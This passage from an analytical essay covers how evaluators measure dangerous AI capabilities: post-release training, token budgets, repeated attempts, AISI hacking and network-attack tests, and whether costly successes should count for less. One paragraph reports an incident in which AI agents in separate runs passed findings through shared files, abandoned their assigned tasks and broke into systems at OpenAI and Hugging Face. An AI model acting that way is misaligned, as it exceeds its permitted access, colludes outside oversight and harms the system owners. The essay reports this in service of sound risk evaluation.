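This is better evidence than a test of the untouched model because it allows for changes that attackers can make. But it supports only a limited conclusion, because OpenAI's researchers may have missed a better training method or somebody may discover one later, and a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The conclusion also depends on OpenAI having been right about o3.

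The experiment compared the model's performance after a large training effort. It wasn't designed to measure learning efficiency, so the model could have reached that performance after a hundred examples or a hundred thousand. The final performance may be enough for a developer deciding whether to release the weights. If it had been above the threshold, the developer would also need to know how early in training the model crossed it, because that determines how many attackers could repeat the training. Researchers could measure this by saving copies of the model during training and testing each one.

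Later models may have more room to improve. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than Kimi K3, although the two share a base and differ mostly in their later training. This shows that a low score for one version of a model may be a poor guide to what the same base can do after more training. But the later training was a major effort by an AI company, so the improvement doesn't show that a small group could do the same in a week.

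### Whether slow learning can lower a risk estimate

A model that scores below the threshold but learns quickly should get a higher risk estimate than its score alone would justify, provided that someone could train it. Training is easiest with open weights. With a closed model, an attacker would have to steal the weights or use a training service offered by the developer. Attackers can also teach a model through the prompt, without changing its weights. The filtered biology models answered well when researchers gave them the relevant abstracts, and Astra learned the rules of each ARC game as it played.

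Lowering an estimate because a model learns slowly is harder to justify. If the model already passes the test, the attacker doesn't need it to learn anything else. An exception might be a harm that requires adapting to new defences over several weeks. A slow learner would be less dangerous there, but an evaluator can test this directly by changing the defences partway through. If the model fails, that failure is a reason to lower the estimate, and a separate deduction for slow learning would count the same weakness twice.

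A developer can reasonably set a smaller safety margin for a model that learns slowly. Suppose the developer sets its limit at 55% instead of 70% to allow for 15 points of improvement after release. If serious attempts at worst-case training improve the model by only 3 points, the developer has a case for a smaller margin, though the model's measured score stays the same. The developer should keep some of the margin for methods that nobody has tried, and repeat the experiment as methods improve. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't justify a smaller margin, because a model can be bad at unfamiliar games and still need very little training to finish learning a subject that it mostly knows.

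## Performance measured across a range of budgets

Learning efficiency affects how much more training a model needs before it becomes dangerous. Once training is over, what matters is how well the system performs with a given amount of computation, which a performance curve shows.

### Grasp and grind

Sunehag defines a system's *grasp* of a task as the performance it can reach at each amount of work, given a fixed limit on outside information. If w(q) is the least work the system needs to reach performance level q, its grasp at budget w is the set of levels for which w(q) ≤ w. A system with low grasp may still succeed through *grind*, which means using a large amount of work. For example, a chess novice might grind for an hour to find a move that an expert, with a better grasp of the position, sees at a glance.

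The limit on information exists because a hint can replace work the system would otherwise have to do, so an evaluator comparing two systems has to give both the same help.

Some results take a lot of work even though they are easy to specify. A chess endgame table lists every legal position with only a few pieces left and records whether it is won, drawn or lost. The rules of chess determine every entry, so a short program can generate the table, but running that program takes an enormous amount of computation. Sunehag calls such a result deep. Its computational depth is the least work needed to produce it from instructions that are about as short as possible. A long string of random digits is complex but shallow, because any program that prints it has to contain the whole string and so needs no search to print it.

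A chess engine that has an endgame table does almost no work when it reaches a listed position, because somebody did the work earlier. *Acquisition depth* is the depth of the earlier task of producing a system with the required capability. Suppose an engine needs 101 seconds to calculate the result of a position and one second to look it up. If building the table takes a million seconds, the lookups save that much time after 10,000 positions. Someone watching the engine play would see only the one-second lookups. Training a language model also moves work from use to preparation, and a performance curve shows only the work done during use.

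A program can do little work during use without relying on stored answers. Sunehag describes a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Simulating the row to find the value of one cell after 1,024 steps takes 524,800 updates. But when the number of steps is a power of two, the contributions of the cells in between cancel out, and the answer is the cell's starting value plus that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. A short program that uses this fact scans along the row and does one addition. It has better grasp than the simulation without storing any answers.

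### Curves that cross

One system's grasp dominates another's if it can reach every performance level the other reaches with no more work. Often neither system's dominates, because their performance curves cross. For example, *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compares two strategies for a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, on 15 hard programming tasks. In best-of-N, the model writes several separate programs and solves the task if any of them works. In a feedback loop, it runs its program, sees what went wrong and revises it.

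| Token budget | Best-of-N | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| 5,000 | 77.8% | 93.3% |

The small fall for best-of-N is within the noise. At 20,000 tokens, the feedback loop solved nearly everything, while best-of-N had levelled off well below 100%.

Any single score for these two strategies depends on how the budgets are weighted. If we average the two rows, best-of-N is ahead, 78.9% to 75.6%. If we give the larger budget twice the weight, the feedback loop is ahead, 81.5% to 78.5%. The results give no basis for choosing the weights. An attacker could pick whichever strategy suited their budget, so an evaluator interested in risk should use the higher score at each budget.

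The budget can also change how models rank. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four models with budgets of 64 to 4,096 tokens per question, and their order changed with the budget on all three benchmarks. Those budgets are tiny by current standards, but rankings also change over much longer periods. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people on a programming contest problem that has no known best solution, so entrants can keep improving their answers. The agents' progress flattened within a day, while the strongest human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them.

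Which tasks an agent does best on can depend on how much time it has. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write practice tasks that are meant to be neither too easy nor too hard for another model. When researchers raised Kimi K3's time limit from 45 minutes to 180, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. It improved most on the set of tasks where it had been weakest, and a different set became its best. An agent could find out how hard a draft task was for the other model only by running that model on it, and 45 minutes was too short for this.

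### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to use a larger budget is to try again. The chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is each try's chance of success. Suppose a model writes a working exploit once in a thousand tries, so p = 0.001. An attacker needs 693 tries for a 50% chance of success and 4,603 for a 99% chance.

An evaluator could easily miss this ability, since five tries would have only a 0.5% chance of including a success. Even 300 failures in a row would rule out only success rates of about 1% or higher, because a model with a 1% success rate would produce such a run about 5% of the time. To rule out a success rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence, the evaluator would need to see 2,995 failures in a row. That is more than four times as many tries as the attacker needs for an even chance of success, so it can take more tries to show that a model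 lacks a rare ability than to exploit it.

The formula assumes that someone can recognise a success. Sunehag calls a test sound if every output that passes it also meets the real goal. If an unsound test for a working exploit wrongly passed 1% of failures, a thousand tries would produce about one real success and ten false ones, and the first output to pass would be genuine only about one time in eleven. Running each exploit on a copy of the target would identify the false ones, but checking a candidate pathogen might take weeks of laboratory work.

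The formula also assumes that the tries are independent, which is false if they share a cause of failure. Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time against a tenth of targets and never against the others. Its average success rate is still 0.001, but with 693 tries at each target it would break into only about 10% of them, and further tries would add almost nothing. A similar pattern appeared in Humanity's First Exam, where about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

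Repeated tries can also do better than the formula predicts if the system learns from its failures. Liu and colleagues measured this by comparing solutions in pairs and giving them Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. If ten independent tries compete against one, the best of the eleven is ten times as likely to come from the ten as to be the single try. A tenfold increase in independent tries is therefore worth exactly 400 points, whatever the task. An agent that gains more than this from a tenfold increase in tokens is making good use of its earlier work.

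In one study, four agents worked on 14 open-ended tasks for up to 100 million tokens. Several at first gained more than 400 rating points per tenfold increase in tokens, but averaged over all the tasks, every agent had fallen below that rate by the largest budgets. Starting again would then have been a better use of tokens than continuing. On one shape-packing problem, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions gave a rating 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones. These differences mean the three-session result would win about 82% of comparisons with the long session's result and 89% with the result from the ten short ones.

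### The AI Security Institute's experiments

In a June 2026 study, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI measured the performance of 12 models across a range of token budgets on seven benchmarks. Six models, three versions each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, were tested on five of the benchmarks, which covered command-line tasks (TerminalBench), changes to existing software (SWE-Bench Pro), research-level mathematics (FrontierMath), medical conversations (HealthBench) and specialist questions from many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam). The other two benchmarks tested hacking and used results that AISI had already collected. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag challenges, and five attempted a long attack on a simulated network. The largest budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on the simulated network.

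Each model ran ten times on every task in the five main benchmarks. In half of the runs, it was told after each submission whether its answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other half, it was told only that its answer had been saved. It could submit up to 999 answers in a run. When a run grew too long for the model to process at once, the model summarized the earlier part and continued from the summary. A run ended early if a separate AI model judged that at least the last three submissions all gave the same answer.

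The table shows the average gains in percentage points. The third column compares the largest budget with the top of the range that evaluators usually allow. The fourth compares a model's first submission with its best. The last compares one long run with ten runs that share the same total budget.

| Benchmark | Usual and largest budgets (tokens) | Larger budget | Resubmitting | Ten parallel runs |
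|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million; 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million; 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million; 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000; 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000; 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The gain from a larger budget depends partly on the starting budget. Scores on TerminalBench rose only 1.3 points because evaluators already allow up to 7.3 million tokens. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget is raised from 1 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

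A larger budget also doesn't help if the model stops before using it. Without feedback, more than 90% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating itself. On SWE-Bench Pro, fewer than 8% of those runs used all 30 million tokens, and with feedback almost none did. The gain of 0.3 points is therefore weak evidence of what the models could have done with another 14 million tokens of useful work. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) similarly found that five models allowed up to $50 per task used less than two-thirds of it on average, and only moderately more tokens than with a $10 limit.

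Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro the gains were 16.0 and 12.7. On the other three benchmarks, feedback didn't reliably change whether a model eventually succeeded. Such feedback may be unrealistic for a specialist question, since anyone who could tell a model that its answer is wrong would probably know the answer. It is more realistic for hacking, where the target usually shows whether an exploit has worked.

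### Where the curves levelled off

McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as still rising if the last doubling of the budget added more than about 0.3 percentage points. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag challenges at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. Results on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam were mixed.

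The standard for "still rising" is easy to meet. Each model made 355 runs at the capture-the-flag challenges, so two successes after 25 million tokens would be enough. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, provides further evidence that the late gains in hacking are real. About 8% of its tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

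Newer models did better at large budgets mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solvable by a model if at least two separate runs solved it. Between the oldest and newest models, the share of solvable tasks rose by an estimated 49 percentage points on the capture-the-flag challenges and 63 on FrontierMath, but only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro.

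Efficiency gains were less consistent. On the capture-the-flag challenges it could solve, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. But the oldest could solve fewer of the hard ones, so the two models' figures cover different tasks. On the 27 challenges that every model could solve, the newest needed about 40% as many. Token use did not clearly fall on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. A measure that tracked only the tokens needed for tasks older models could already solve would therefore have missed much of the progress.

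Parallel runs helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model answers questions without tools. Ten short runs beat one long run once the total budget passed about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the other three benchmarks, ten runs did better only near the largest budget, presumably because each run needs many tokens to make progress. Newer models benefited less from parallel runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

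Another AI model graded the answers on those two question-answering benchmarks, so some of the gain could have come from wrong answers that it marked correct. McFadyen and colleagues checked this with stronger graders. On Humanity's Last Exam, they found that the original grader had marked one of 2,186 wrong answers correct. At that rate, about 0.05%, grading errors would add at most half a percentage point over ten tries, compared with a measured gain of 18.9 points.

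### The simulated network attack

The longest task in the study was The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks). The attacker has to break in, steal passwords, move between machines and take data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Three of the five models were still making progress when their budgets ran out. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, levelled off early, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, also levelled off, but after completing, on average, most of the steps.

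According to AISI, no model completed the whole attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 20 million and recorded only complete attacks would have scored every model zero at every budget, and might have concluded that more tokens made no difference. Counting completed steps shows whether a model gets closer to finishing the attack as the budget grows.

As a token budget shrinks, the longest tasks are the first that models fail to complete. For 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any model used to complete the task. Each doubling of the human time multiplied the tokens needed by about 1.6 to 2, although individual tasks varied a lot around that trend.

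The token budget affects estimates of how quickly AI is improving as well as what it can do. AISI measures progress by the length of hacking task that the leading models can complete 80% of the time. Across the past year's models, that length grew about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. The longest estimates are rough, though. The top figure at 50 million tokens was 14 hours, but as of May 2026 the longest task in AISI's set took a person 12 hours, so the figure probably relies on extending the trend beyond the tasks tested.

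### Claims that a model is below a threshold

If a curve is still rising when the test stops, the evaluator can conclude only that the model is below the threshold at the budgets tested. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could take it past a threshold. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If the same pattern held in this example, each doubling would add about 5.4 points, and the model would reach a 50% threshold at about 650 million tokens.

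That figure is an extrapolation, and the curve might level off or steepen before that point. The developer can check it by testing the model at 650 million tokens, or it can argue that the attackers it is worried about wouldn't use that many. But the 30% result doesn't show that the model would stay below 50% at every budget.

A curve that has levelled off below the threshold is better evidence, provided the evaluator knows why it levelled off. The model may have reached the limit of its ability, or it may have been repeating the same answer or using software that manages long tasks badly. To check, an evaluator could change the agent design, or divide the same budget among several runs, and see whether the curve starts rising again. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple agent design and describe their results as a lower bound on what a more elaborate one might achieve.

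By contrast, a model that passes the threshold at any budget can do so at that budget, even if it failed at every smaller one. So an evaluator who can run only one test should usually run it at the highest relevant budget, although this won't show whether the model could have succeeded with less. AISI is trying to reduce the cost of testing by predicting results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. Those predictions will be hard to make from older models' curves, because newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks even though they do better on average.

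### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

More computation doesn't always improve accuracy. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, controlled how long two open-weight models reasoned about problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. If a model was about to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The better model's accuracy rose from 28.2% with 500 tokens to 55.8% with 12,000, then fell to 54.9% with 16,000. On one problem, it correctly answered 220 after 4,000 tokens, then reasoned that it had counted some cases twice and changed its answer to 198.

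The fall on AIME is too small to mean much, since 0.9 percentage points is about half a problem out of 60. The same model's accuracy on a set of 198 science questions fell from 55.6% with 10,000 tokens to 53.1% with 16,000, a difference of about five questions. Both models are small and old, and they might have done better if they had been able to stop on their own.

To check this, Zhou and colleagues looked at cases where the model had reasoned at length without being made to. Accuracy was again lower when the reasoning was longer. But models usually reason longer about harder problems, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway. In *APEX-Accounting*, models scored higher with larger budgets, but at any one budget they did worse on the tasks that used more tokens. Comparing long and short answers at a single budget therefore can't show that the extra reasoning caused the mistakes.

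Testing the same question with different budgets gives better evidence. When Guedes de Souza and Panisson did this, accuracy on between 3% and 19% of questions was lower at some larger budget, even after they allowed for answers cut short by the limit. The affected questions differed from model to model. However, they only tested budgets of up to 4,096 tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues' curves couldn't have shown this problem, because they counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right. When they counted only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro didn't change.

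Whether a risk threshold should count any successful submission or only the last one depends on whether the attacker can recognise a good answer. An attacker who can test each exploit will keep the one that works, even if the model's later attempts are worse. Someone following laboratory instructions may be unable to tell that the third version was better than the tenth, so the last submission is the fairer test for them. In either case, a fall in accuracy at large budgets is a weak reason to call a model safe, because an attacker who knew about it could use a smaller budget.

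### What large budgets cost

Individual runs are fairly cheap, but repeating them gets expensive. In AISI's tests from March 2026, a hacking run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 a run, five runs at each of 71 challenges would cost $3,550 per model. The attacker would pay about $6,930 for an even chance of success with the exploit that works once in a thousand tries, and $46,030 for a 99% chance. The evaluator would have to pay $29,950 to rule out that success rate for a single task.

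Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on those tests, suggests choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI proposes looking for the lowest point to measure capability without overspending.

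That works for finding the most economical budget for an attack, but that budget could be too low for a safety test. Suppose cost is proportional to tokens, and a run of 2 million tokens costs $0.40 while one of 50 million costs $10. With AISI's example success rates of 5% and 30%, each success costs $8 at the smaller budget and about $33 at the larger one. An evaluator who chose the smaller budget would miss every task that a model can solve only in a long run. Calculating the cost per success separately for each task would avoid this, because a task that was never solved at the smaller budget has no cost per success there.

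It also matters whether evaluators set the budget in tokens or dollars. At *APEX-Accounting*'s lowest limit of $1 per task, Claude Fable 5 could use only very few tokens because its price per token was high, so a low score at that limit partly reflected Anthropic's prices. A dollar budget is closer to what an attacker has to plan around, but the result goes out of date whenever prices change. If evaluators record both the tokens used and the price on the day of the test, anyone can later work out what the same performance would cost.

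## Whether costly success should count for less

Evaluators who know what each success costs still have to decide whether a high cost makes a system less dangerous. The usual argument that it does is that expensive attacks have lower expected harm, which is the damage an attack would do multiplied by the chance that it happens.

### Expected harm and the attacker's budget

The argument for a discount runs as follows:

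1. The more an attack costs, the fewer people can pay for it.
2. Those who can pay can make fewer attempts, and may have to wait longer for each result.
3. Fewer and slower attempts do less harm on average.
4. So a capability that costs a lot to use carries less expected harm than the same capability at a low price.

Suppose 1,000 people want to shut down a city's water supply. Of these, 900 have $1,000 each to spend, 95 have $100,000 each and five have $20 million each. All of them can afford the system that finds an exploit for $10, and between them they could run it about 11 million times. Only the five richest can afford the system that costs $10 million per run, and they could run it ten times in total.

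The costly system would be about a million times less harmful if every run did separate damage, but the city has only one water supply, so the risk depends on the chance that at least one person goes ahead. If each person who can afford the attack has a 1% chance of going ahead, the overall chance is almost 100% with the cheap system and 4.9% with the costly one, which only five can afford. That reduces the discount to a factor of about 20. If those five are hostile governments, each with a 50% chance of going ahead, the overall chance with the costly system is 97%, and the discount almost disappears.

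These figures are invented, but they show that the size of the discount depends on who has money and what they want. An evaluator can't learn either of these by testing a model.

Cost deters attackers who want a profit more than those who don't. A criminal gang won't spend $10 million on an attack that brings in a $1 million ransom, even if it has the money. A government that just wants to stop the target's pumps can spend more than any ransom would bring in.

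The argument also works only if whoever causes the harm pays for the computation. Someone using a stolen cloud account doesn't, and neither do AI agents that act against their instructions. Sunehag describes an incident in July 2026 in which agents in hundreds of separate runs at OpenAI passed findings to one another through shared files. Some abandoned their assigned tasks to join collective projects, and the agents broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face. The agents had no budget of their own. Investigators described one of the models as highly persistent, and Sunehag notes that relentless attempts can succeed even when a system understands the task poorly. Giving less weight to success by brute force would lower the risk estimate for this behaviour.

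A high cost might make an attack easier to notice, since a company that sells access to its model can look into a new customer who places a $10 million order. Such checks help less with open-weight models, because an attacker can run them on processors rented from several suppliers.

### What the Navier–Stokes proof cost

An expensive attack can still be fast, contrary to the second premise, because money can pay for many agents to work in parallel. In the Navier–Stokes run that OpenAI reported in September 2026, about 10,000 agents wrote roughly 130 billion output tokens in 88 hours. A single agent working at the same average rate, about 41 tokens a second, would need about 100 years to write as much. Not every task can be divided among agents so well.

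OpenAI hasn't published an exact cost. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra. That is $50 per million tokens, so the 130 billion used for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives a consistent figure, reporting that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". At GPT-5.4 Mini's price, however, the same tokens would cost $585,000, about one-eleventh as much. Both estimates leave out the tokens the agents read, and the internal model may cost more or less to run than Astra.

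It's also unclear which attempts to count in the cost of a success. OpenAI began with all the open Millennium Prize problems and several others, then moved agents to Navier–Stokes when it looked the most promising. Somebody who wanted any major result would have to pay for the failed attempts too. The same question applies to ten earlier mathematical results, each of which OpenAI said had cost less than $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If one attempt in 20 worked, each result would have cost up to $40,000 including the failures.

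A high cost doesn't make the capability less real. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and verify it. A proof that cost $6.5 million has to pass the same check as a cheaper one. The cost does limit how often OpenAI could repeat the achievement, since $100 million would pay for about 15 efforts of the same size. It is weaker evidence about who else could have done it, because OpenAI hadn't released the model and nobody outside the company could have bought the run at any price.

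Sunehag reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had argued, days earlier, that solving such problems is mainly a way to develop understanding. On this view, a solution from an autonomous system with enormous computing power would add almost nothing to mathematics if nobody outside could see how the system found it. That may also be a good reason for mathematicians to value the proof less, but it doesn't carry over to risk, because an attacker can use an exploit without learning anything from it.

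The proof also shows how quickly others can build on a compute-intensive result using much less compute. Sunehag mentions a paper posted the day after OpenAI's release, whose author used a language model to inspect the Lean version and prove a further result from it. OpenAI had also built on an earlier result during the project. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. The Euler work took at most 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for the main effort. Nobody knows how much longer the main effort would have taken without it.

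An exploit that cost $10 million could spread in the same way, but whoever paid for it has a reason to keep it secret, because publication would prompt water companies to repair the flaw. The repair would make every copy of the exploit useless, whereas a theorem stays true. Copying therefore matters most when defenders can't respond quickly, as with instructions for making a pathogen that has no vaccine.

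### How long a high price lasts

Even if nobody leaks the result, reproducing it tends to get cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of more efficient computing. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given amount of money buys better performance, so the biggest spenders can keep their lead even as others reach their earlier level.

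In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz analyze the cost of training models. They imagine three groups: companies that spend heavily to advance the frontier, smaller companies, and individuals or academics with little money. The frontier companies discover a dangerous capability first. As efficiency improves, smaller companies and eventually individuals can train models with the same capability. By then, the frontier companies may have found something more dangerous. Heim and Pilz call the interval before a capability spreads a "critical period", which governments can use to prepare.

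The same reasoning applies to the cost of running a model. Counting a $10 million attack for less is justified only during the critical period, and the length of that period depends on how quickly the price falls. If the price falls by a factor of r each year, a task that costs $1 million today will cost $1,000 after log(1,000) / log(r) years.

No single value of r fits every task. Hardware improvements alone give a slow rate, since Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI processors doubles about every two years. Results on the ARC puzzles suggest a much faster rate. In less than two years, the cost per task fell from $26 for OpenAI's o3 to about 42 cents for a contest-winning system that scored higher on a harder version of the test. This is a 62-fold fall, or about eightfold a year. The comparison is rough because the winning system was built for these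 puzzles and the $26 came from a commercial price list. The table uses both rates and two assumed ones.

| Fall in price each year | Time for a $1 million task to reach $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (hardware alone) | 20 years |
| 3-fold (assumed) | 6.3 years |
| 8-fold (ARC comparison) | 3.3 years |
| 30-fold (assumed) | 2.0 years |

The relevant rate of price decline depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Much of the decline comes from newer models that do the same work more cheaply, and developers can test those models separately. An open-weight model that people have already downloaded gets cheaper to run only as hardware and the software around it improve. In one research experiment, a small software change that let the model reuse its earlier processing of a prompt cut costs about fivefold without affecting performance. Even after a saving like that, a 1,000-fold reduction would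 require a further 200-fold from hardware, which would take about 15 years.

A developer that reviews its decisions often can discount costly successes more than one that can't reverse its decisions. If prices fall eightfold a year and the developer reviews a closed model every six months, a task that costs $1 million today will cost about $354,000 by the next review, and the developer can set its limit accordingly. If it releases the weights, it has to consider what the task might cost for as long as anyone uses the model.

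Because of the performance effect, a government with $10 million to spend will be able to buy more dangerous capabilities next year, so the evaluator has to keep testing at that budget as well. But the same effect may also let the companies with the most computation find and repair flaws before poorer attackers can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this will work everywhere, because even a very capable model of proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

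Their model also assumes that each group uses only the AI systems it trains. When a company releases a system's weights or a thief steals them, others avoid the training cost, and only the cost of running the system limits them. The critical period could then be much shorter than the fall in training costs suggests.

### Copies and fixed hardware

In some cases, efficiency is what makes a system dangerous, because it lets someone with a fixed amount of hardware run more copies.

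If a later model could do the same work as the Navier–Stokes agents with a tenth as many tokens, and each token took the same compute to produce, OpenAI's hardware could do the work of 100,000 such agents. A peak measure would show no improvement, since both models can prove the theorem. Similarly, suppose an attacker has $10 million and wants to disable 10,000 water companies that each use different software. A system that costs $10 million per exploit could disable one company, while a system that costs $1,000 per exploit could disable them all.

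The clearest case is AI research. Companies develop new models partly by running experiments on expensive processors, and they never have enough processors to try every idea. A system that learns as much from half the experiments would let a company progress faster without buying more hardware. Several developers' safety frameworks treat automated AI research as a dangerous capability because it could speed up development of all the others.

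*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments. It uses eight open-ended research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 processor and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next. Each run ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

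Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. They tested 20 models with six runs per task and scored each model in two ways.

- The compute multiplier compares the processor time that the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2.
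- The performance multiplier compares their final scores, regardless of how much processor time they used. A weak starting solution counts as 0 and the expert's final score as 1.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a compute multiplier of 2.3, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the compute multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

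An evaluator who looked only at final scores would therefore have missed the acceleration. This can happen when the last part of a task is hard. Suppose the expert's score rises from 0.9 to 1.0 during the second half of the 40 hours. A model that reaches 1.0 in 20 hours is twice as efficient, but it may reach only 1.05 in the remaining 20 hours.

The results may not carry over to a large AI company. All the tasks have clear scores that take minutes to calculate, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They also had another model classify 540 of the submitted solutions, and it found none with a wholly new component. Each run used one processor, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time, not that half as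 many processors would be enough.

The choice of resource affects the comparison at least as much. The compute multiplier counts processor time spent on experiments and ignores the tokens the model uses while thinking. This makes sense if experiments are the bottleneck, because extra thinking can be worthwhile if it avoids a wasted experiment. When the researchers made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, and its total cost rose by 53%. A penalty on tokens would have discouraged this extra thinking. In dollars, Opus 5.5 looks far more efficient than its multiplier of 2.3 suggests, since an average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

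METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the finding as a possible doubling of the speed of AI progress at the company. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. But METR asked the right question for this kind of risk, which is how much faster a company progresses with the processors and staff it has.

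### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, does not count the resources the AI system uses. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR has each model attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, six times each. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and the model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, whether the model needs five minutes or a day.

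METR's time horizon is close to a peak measure, because METR checks that each model had enough tokens. But a model can't get a long horizon just by repeating short tasks. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people or AI agents could each do one.

More attempts also help less than a 50% success rate might suggest. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker would gain much by paying for more attempts of the same kind only on the tasks with mixed results.

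It is also useful to compare the cost of an AI system's success with the cost of human labour. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed for their experts, a 20-hour attack like the one on AISI's simulated network would cost $2,380 in labour. If the same attack cost $100,000 with an AI system, the system would add little danger from anyone who could hire a willing expert, but more from people who couldn't, perhaps because the experts had scruples or might go to the police. At present, cost is rarely the obstacle for tasks of this length. AISI's hacking runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so a discount based on human wages would hardly ever apply to them.

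Time horizons would be a poor basis for a precise threshold at current levels of ability. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the threshold were a 40-hour week, we couldn't tell from this result whether the model had reached it. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

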